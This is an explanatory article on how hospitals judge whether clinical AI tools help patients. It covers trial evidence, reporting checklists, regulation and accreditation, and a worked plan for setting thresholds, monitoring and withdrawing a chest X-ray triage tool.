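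They think many of the disappointing results came from how staff received the output. In a Danish trial with 5,242 emergency calls, software recognised cardiac arrests well, but dispatchers often ignored its alerts. Dispatchers recognised 93.7% of cardiac arrests with the alerts and 90.5% without, a difference that was not significant. Tools built into existing routines seemed to do better than those that added an alert or a risk score. This pattern is plausible, but no trial tested it by randomising between the two kinds of tool.

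The labels also leave out important details. One "neutral" trial set out to test whether an AI lifestyle coach was non-inferior to a human coach for people at risk of diabetes, and found that it was. One "positive" trial found that software helped doctors add 4.6 times as many missing diagnoses to patients' records, but later measures of care quality did not improve. A simple count also gives a trial with 20 participants as much weight as one covering thousands of patients.

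The control groups varied just as much. Thirty trials used standard care, 12 used a human-delivered alternative, and 12 used no treatment or a waiting list. Many of the trials tested chatbots and apps for patients, and someone on a waiting list may improve less than someone who gets any attention. A hospital that already offers telephone support would learn little from a comparison with a waiting list.

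Weak methods do not obviously explain the favourable results, since 13 of the 16 trials that the reviewers rated as having a low risk of bias were positive. Publication bias is harder to dismiss. It arises when researchers or journals are less likely to publish disappointing results. For example, if 50 of 100 trials were positive, but only 40 of those and 14 of the others were published, a review would find 54 trials, 74% of them positive.

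Nobody knows whether anything like that happened. Ceccarelli and colleagues did not pool the results or run a formal test for publication bias. They searched a trial registry but included only registrations with posted results, so trials that finished but never reported results would be missing. They take some confidence from an earlier review of 86 trials, 73.4% of which were favourable, but it relied on the same published literature, so unpublished failures would distort both reviews.

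### What trial reports should include

The DECIDE-AI checklist, published in 2022, helps readers to judge whether a trial applies to their own hospital. It covers early studies in live care, such as the SHAKED trial. Authors who follow it report who used the tool and how they were trained, how often users followed its advice, what errors and safety problems occurred, and whether anyone changed the software during the study. They also report how usable the tool was and how users' performance changed as they gained experience.

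CONSORT-AI, from 2020, adds AI-specific items to the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. Authors should state the software version, how staff supplied data to it, what happened when data were missing or of poor quality, and how the output contributed to decisions. They should also report an analysis of the tool's errors or explain why they did not do one.

The AI Consult researchers followed CONSORT-AI and reported the model, the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and the settings they used, so a hospital can check whether a vendor is offering the same system. If the vendor has since replaced the model or rewritten its instructions, the trial tested a different product. The new one may be better, but the hospital would need evidence of that.

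## How hospitals set thresholds, monitor and withdraw a tool

A trial tests one version of a tool at particular hospitals over a limited time. A hospital that buys the tool still has to choose a threshold, check that its own patients benefit and decide in advance what would justify switching it off. Regulators and accreditors leave most of this to the hospital.

### What regulators and accreditors ask for

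Most AI devices reach US hospitals through an FDA process called 510(k) clearance, in which the developer shows that a device is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. The evidence usually comes from a standalone test on stored cases, sometimes with a reader study. Developers therefore compare the device with an older one or with clinicians in an experiment, and seldom with a hospital's current care.

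FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that developers test many AI devices mainly on past cases or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The FDA asked hospitals and developers what they measure, what prompts a closer look and how they respond when performance falls. It did not ask how care with a device compares with care without it, and it proposed no new rules. The website Ethical Psychology reports that the FDA has also signalled looser oversight of some decision-support software, which leaves more of that oversight to developers and health systems.

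In September 2025, the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, jointly published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. The guidance advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool, test it on local data, check it more often the closer it is to treatment decisions, and report safety problems. Its closest recommendation to a comparison with current care is to assess outcomes relevant to the tool's use. A hospital could confirm every quarter that a tool still detects 90% of collapsed lungs without measuring whether patients get a chest drain sooner.

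Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) point out in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance is not part of the accreditation hospitals need to bill insurers, though courts may draw on it when judging whether a hospital took reasonable care. The Joint Commission has since launched a certification that is also voluntary. It assesses how an organisation manages AI, not individual tools, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*.

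CHAI's own *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) is more specific about testing. It sets out a silent trial, a small pilot to assess real-world impact, and then an audit to decide whether to "maintain, refine or sunset" the tool. It recommends clear criteria for withdrawal but doesn't specify what to compare the pilot's results with.

Britain comes closer to requiring a comparison with current care. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to use, asks developers of tools that guide diagnosis or treatment for studies that make this comparison. In 2023 it called for more research before the NHS used AI to analyse chest X-rays of patients referred by family doctors, and LungIMPACT later tested that use. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices, requires manufacturers to monitor the safety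 and performance of products in use, but not to compare them with current care. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed to December 2027 and August 2028, do not require the comparison either.

### What hospitals check

In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic records. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports how many of those hospitals evaluated their models.

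| What the hospital evaluated | At least some models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Performance after launch | 79% | 58% |

Most of the remaining hospitals answered "don't know" when asked about these checks; 15% gave that answer for accuracy and 21% for bias. The chief information officer typically answered for the hospital, so in many hospitals the people responsible for the software may not know whether anyone has tested it.

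An earlier analysis by Nong and colleagues, which Palmieri and colleagues cite, reported lower figures. Of hospitals using predictive models in 2023, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Chang and colleagues report that 63% of hospitals checked accuracy and 44% checked for bias in all or most of their models that year, while 80% and 73% did so for at least some. Nong and colleagues' figures therefore seem to leave out hospitals that tested only a few models.

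These surveys can't show how many hospitals know whether a tool improves care. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes questions about accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch. A hospital that ran a six-month silent trial and one that spent an afternoon checking 50 old cases could both report evaluating accuracy.

Resources make a large difference to whether hospitals use and evaluate AI. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in larger systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones, and system members were also more likely to evaluate it locally. Imaging tools can be harder to monitor. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret images in 2025. Nearly three-quarters of those hospitals got the tools only from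 sources other than their records supplier, so they may have to combine data from separate systems to see what happened to patients after a scan.

In Chang and colleagues' survey, about three-quarters of hospitals held more than one group or person accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. Several reviewers may catch more problems than one, but someone still needs the authority to switch a tool off.

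### How Stanford reviews a tool

Stanford Health Care in California assesses every new AI tool before adopting it, using a process called FURM, short for fair, useful and reliable AI models. Chief executive David Entwistle told Becker's Hospital Review (*Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI*) that the organisation starts by asking what it needs to improve.

*Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes six assessments of clinical AI tools. In the first stage of an assessment, reviewers define the problem, look for ethical conflicts, estimate how many patients would benefit and project the costs. They then work out whether the tool will run on the hospital's systems and who will act on its output. Finally, they plan how to monitor the tool in use. After the six assessments, two tools moved on to planning and implementation.

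The estimate of benefit takes staff capacity into account. Stanford has assessed a tool that flags patients who may have undiagnosed peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. The benefit of such a tool depends on how many of the flagged patients the clinic can test and how many of them doctors would have diagnosed anyway.

Nigam Shah, who helped create FURM and co-wrote the paper on realised net benefit, said in Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care* that a tool's benefit is "inextricably tied to the workflow in which it operates". FURM gives workflow more weight than the accreditation guidance does. But an estimate made before launch relies on assumptions about how often staff will act on the output, so the hospital still has to measure what happens after launch.

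Stanford also has unusual resources. A research team there won about $1 million just to develop the ethics part of the process, according to Stanford FSI's *Stanford Team Wins PCORI Funding Award to Build Ethical Assessment Process*. Other hospitals can use the framework for free, but they need people who can run the simulations.

### Whether to wait for better evidence

Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg think hospitals are adopting AI faster than anyone can show that it helps patients. Their *Nature Medicine* article, *Is AI actually improving healthcare?*, criticised research incentives. Isenegger (2026), in *Is AI in Hospitals Really Helping Patients?*, summarises their answer to the title question as "in many cases we don't know". They call for more randomised trials, outcomes that matter to patients, monitoring after launch and stronger regulatory standards.

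One example is the AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. Doctors like scribes, and early studies suggest that they reduce burnout. But if a scribe leaves out a symptom, the omission could affect a later decision, and a satisfaction survey would not detect it. Developments Today adds that tools become harder to evaluate and remove once a hospital has trained staff and built routines around them, so the best time to collect evidence is before a full launch.

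The strongest practical objection is that most hospitals are too small to run trials. Palmieri and colleagues say that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, though the share in the 2025 survey was about half. If a sepsis alert lowers deaths from 10% to 9.2%, a trial would need about 40,000 patients with sepsis to detect the difference. A hospital that treats 50 a year would take 800 years to enrol them.

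Palmieri and colleagues would prefer that an authoritative body do much of the testing once. They argue that hospitals don't have to test every doctor's competence because state licensing agencies have already done so, but no such agency exists for AI. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) proposed a network of private laboratories to take on this role. The Biden administration was sympathetic to the plan, but the Trump administration opposes it. Critics also worry that a coalition with so many industry members would entrench the dominant vendors.

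A central laboratory could measure how accurately software reads scans, and a trial across many hospitals could test whether the workflow helps. Neither would show problems at a particular hospital, such as having no radiologist at night. A small hospital could rely on others for evidence that the tool helps and check a few things itself, such as how many alerts its staff get and how long its patients wait.

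Waiting can also deprive patients of a benefit. Cardiologist Eric Topol writes of "missed opportunities" as well as "missing evidence" in *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*. If stroke software lets treatment start 11 minutes sooner, and this reduces disability in three of every 100 treated patients, six patients would miss that benefit at a centre that treats 100 a year and waits two years. But with computer-aided detection in mammography, waiting for better evidence would have saved money, and patients would have lost no measurable benefit. Delay is hard to justify when a good trial has tested a similar workflow, but much easier when the only evidence is an accuracy study.

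### A monitoring plan for one imaging tool

Suppose a hospital group takes 250 chest X-rays a day, about six of which show a collapsed lung. It buys software that moves suspected cases to the top of the reading list. The numbers in this plan are invented.

The hospital first uses a silent trial to choose the threshold.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Collapsed lungs flagged per day | False alarms per day |
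|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 75% | 99% | 4.7 | 2 |
| Medium | 90% | 95% | 5.6 | 12 |
| Low | 95% | 88% | 5.9 | 29 |

Moving from the high threshold to the medium one adds about ten false alarms for each extra collapsed lung flagged, and moving from medium to low adds about 55. If the radiologists agree that finding one more case early is worth opening 20 normal X-rays out of turn, they should choose the medium threshold.

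The primary measure should be close to what matters for patients. Here it is the share of patients with a collapsed lung for whom a doctor decides on treatment within an hour of the X-ray, which was 60% in the year before the launch. A second radiologist re-reads a random sample of the X-rays reported as normal, to include patients whose collapsed lung the first reader missed.

#### Days without the tool

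The hospital hides the flags on one randomly chosen day each week to keep a continuing comparison group. Hiding them for randomly chosen patients would be less fair, because patients with visible flags would move ahead of those patients on the same list and make them wait longer than they would have without the tool. Switching over in the early morning, when the list is shortest, limits how much work carries over from one day to the next.

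In four weeks the hospital sees about 175 patients with a collapsed lung, 150 on days with the tool and 25 on days without it. After 24 weeks the results might look like this:

| | Patients | Treatment decision within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Days with the tool | 900 | 675 (75%) |
| Days without the tool | 150 | 90 (60%) |

The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 23, so the tool is clearly helping. If the difference had been five points, the interval would have run from below zero to about 13, and the hospital would have needed to continue the comparison for longer. At a 15-point difference, about 22 of the 150 patients waited more than an hour for a decision because the tool was off, so once the benefit is clear, the hospital may reasonably switch it off on fewer days.

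#### Balancing measures

A balancing measure checks whether an improvement in one part of care has made another part worse. The hospital chooses these measures and their limits before it launches the tool.

| Balancing measure | Expected value | Review if |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged X-rays reported within four hours | 90% | Below 87% |
| False alarms per day | 12 | Above 16 |
| Average reading time per X-ray | 3.0 minutes | Above 3.3 minutes |
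| Collapsed lungs that radiologists find without the tool | 85% | Below 80% |

The limit on reading time is strict because even slightly slower reading can greatly lengthen the queue when radiologists are busy.

AHRQ, a US federal agency that studies health care quality, warns that people monitor automated systems poorly, especially highly reliable ones. The last row tests for deskilling by measuring the radiologists' own sensitivity on days when the flags are hidden. A year of these days includes about 325 cases of collapsed lung, enough to measure that sensitivity to within four percentage points.

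#### The control chart

Results vary from month to month even when nothing has changed. A control chart plots each result against limits that chance alone would rarely cross:

limits = p ± 3 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

Here *p* is the usual share and *n* is the number of patients in each period. With a usual share of 75% and 150 patients every four weeks, the limits are:

0.75 ± 3 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 150) = 0.75 ± 0.106

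The hospital should therefore investigate when the share falls below 64.4% or rises above 85.6%. A share above the upper limit might be due to a recording error.

| Four-week period | Decision within an hour | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 112 of 150 | 74.7% |
| 8 | 107 of 150 | 71.3% |
| 9 | 103 of 150 | 68.7% |
| 10 | 95 of 150 | 63.3% |

The chart crosses the limit in period 10, when the share is still above the original 60%, so the warning comes before the whole benefit is lost.

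Wide limits prevent false alarms but are slow to detect small changes. If the true share fell to 68%, each four-week result would have only about a one-in-six chance of crossing the limit. Hospitals therefore often add a second rule, such as a review when two of any three results fall below a closer limit, here 67.9%.

To detect sudden changes sooner, such as the effect of a new scanner, the hospital can also chart the weekly share of X-rays that the tool flags. The expected share is 7.1%, and with 1,500 X-rays a week the limits are 5.1% and 9.1%. If the share stayed near 7% while treatment decisions slowed, the delay would more likely be in reading the X-rays or reaching a doctor.

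If decisions have slowed by the same amount on the days without the tool, a staff shortage is a better explanation than a faulty tool, and switching the tool off would make care worse. Four weeks provide only 25 such patients, so the hospital has to pool data from several months.

#### Who acts, and when the tool goes off

One named radiologist is responsible for the chart and investigates any signal within a week. That radiologist reports to the hospital's AI committee, which can withdraw the tool, and tells the vendor about any fault. Staff record possible harm in the same incident system they use for drug errors, as the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend. The rules for switching off might be:

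- The radiologist on duty switches the tool off immediately if it attaches flags to the wrong patients, stops processing X-rays, or may have contributed to serious harm.
- The named radiologist switches it off a week after a warning from the chart, unless the investigation has found a cause outside the tool.
- The committee withdraws it if a balancing measure stays beyond its limit for two four-week periods and nobody can fix the problem.
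- The committee also withdraws it if the confidence interval for its benefit, after an agreed maximum of a year, still includes zero.

The last rule matters because a harmless but useless tool rarely triggers an alarm. Without an end date, the hospital could keep paying for it for years.

When a hospital switches a tool off, it should, where possible, keep the software running but hide its output from staff. The hospital can then look for the fault without exposing patients to it. Staff return to the old reading order, which is safe only if the hospital has kept enough radiologists.

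### When the vendor updates the software

The FDA can approve a plan for future changes when it authorises a device. DiMe's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), a report for an American Medical Association meeting, says these plans let developers update a product repeatedly under regulatory oversight. A tool can therefore change without a new clearance, and the hospital may learn of the change only if its contract requires notice.

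Before switching versions, the hospital runs both on the same stored X-rays. Suppose it uses 300 that show a collapsed lung, 60 of them taken at the bedside because the patients were too ill to move.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Found, all 300 | 270 (90%) | 276 (92%) |
| Found, 60 bedside X-rays | 54 (90%) | 45 (75%) |
| Found, other 240 | 216 (90%) | 231 (96%) |
| False alarms per 1,000 patients without a collapsed lung | 50 | 70 |

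At this hospital, the new version would miss nine more collapsed lungs among the sickest patients and raise false alarms from 12 a day to 17, which is over the agreed limit, even though a vendor could accurately describe it as more sensitive. With a higher threshold, the tool would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the bedside cases. The hospital should keep the old version, or use the new one only for patients who can come to the X-ray department.

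If an update passes this test, the hospital runs it silently for a few weeks to check that it works with live data. It then sets new limits for the weekly flag rate, because a different version may flag a different share of X-rays. The hospital keeps the original 60% on the main chart so that staff notice a series of small losses. The vendor should also keep the old version available for a few months in case the hospital has to withdraw the new one.
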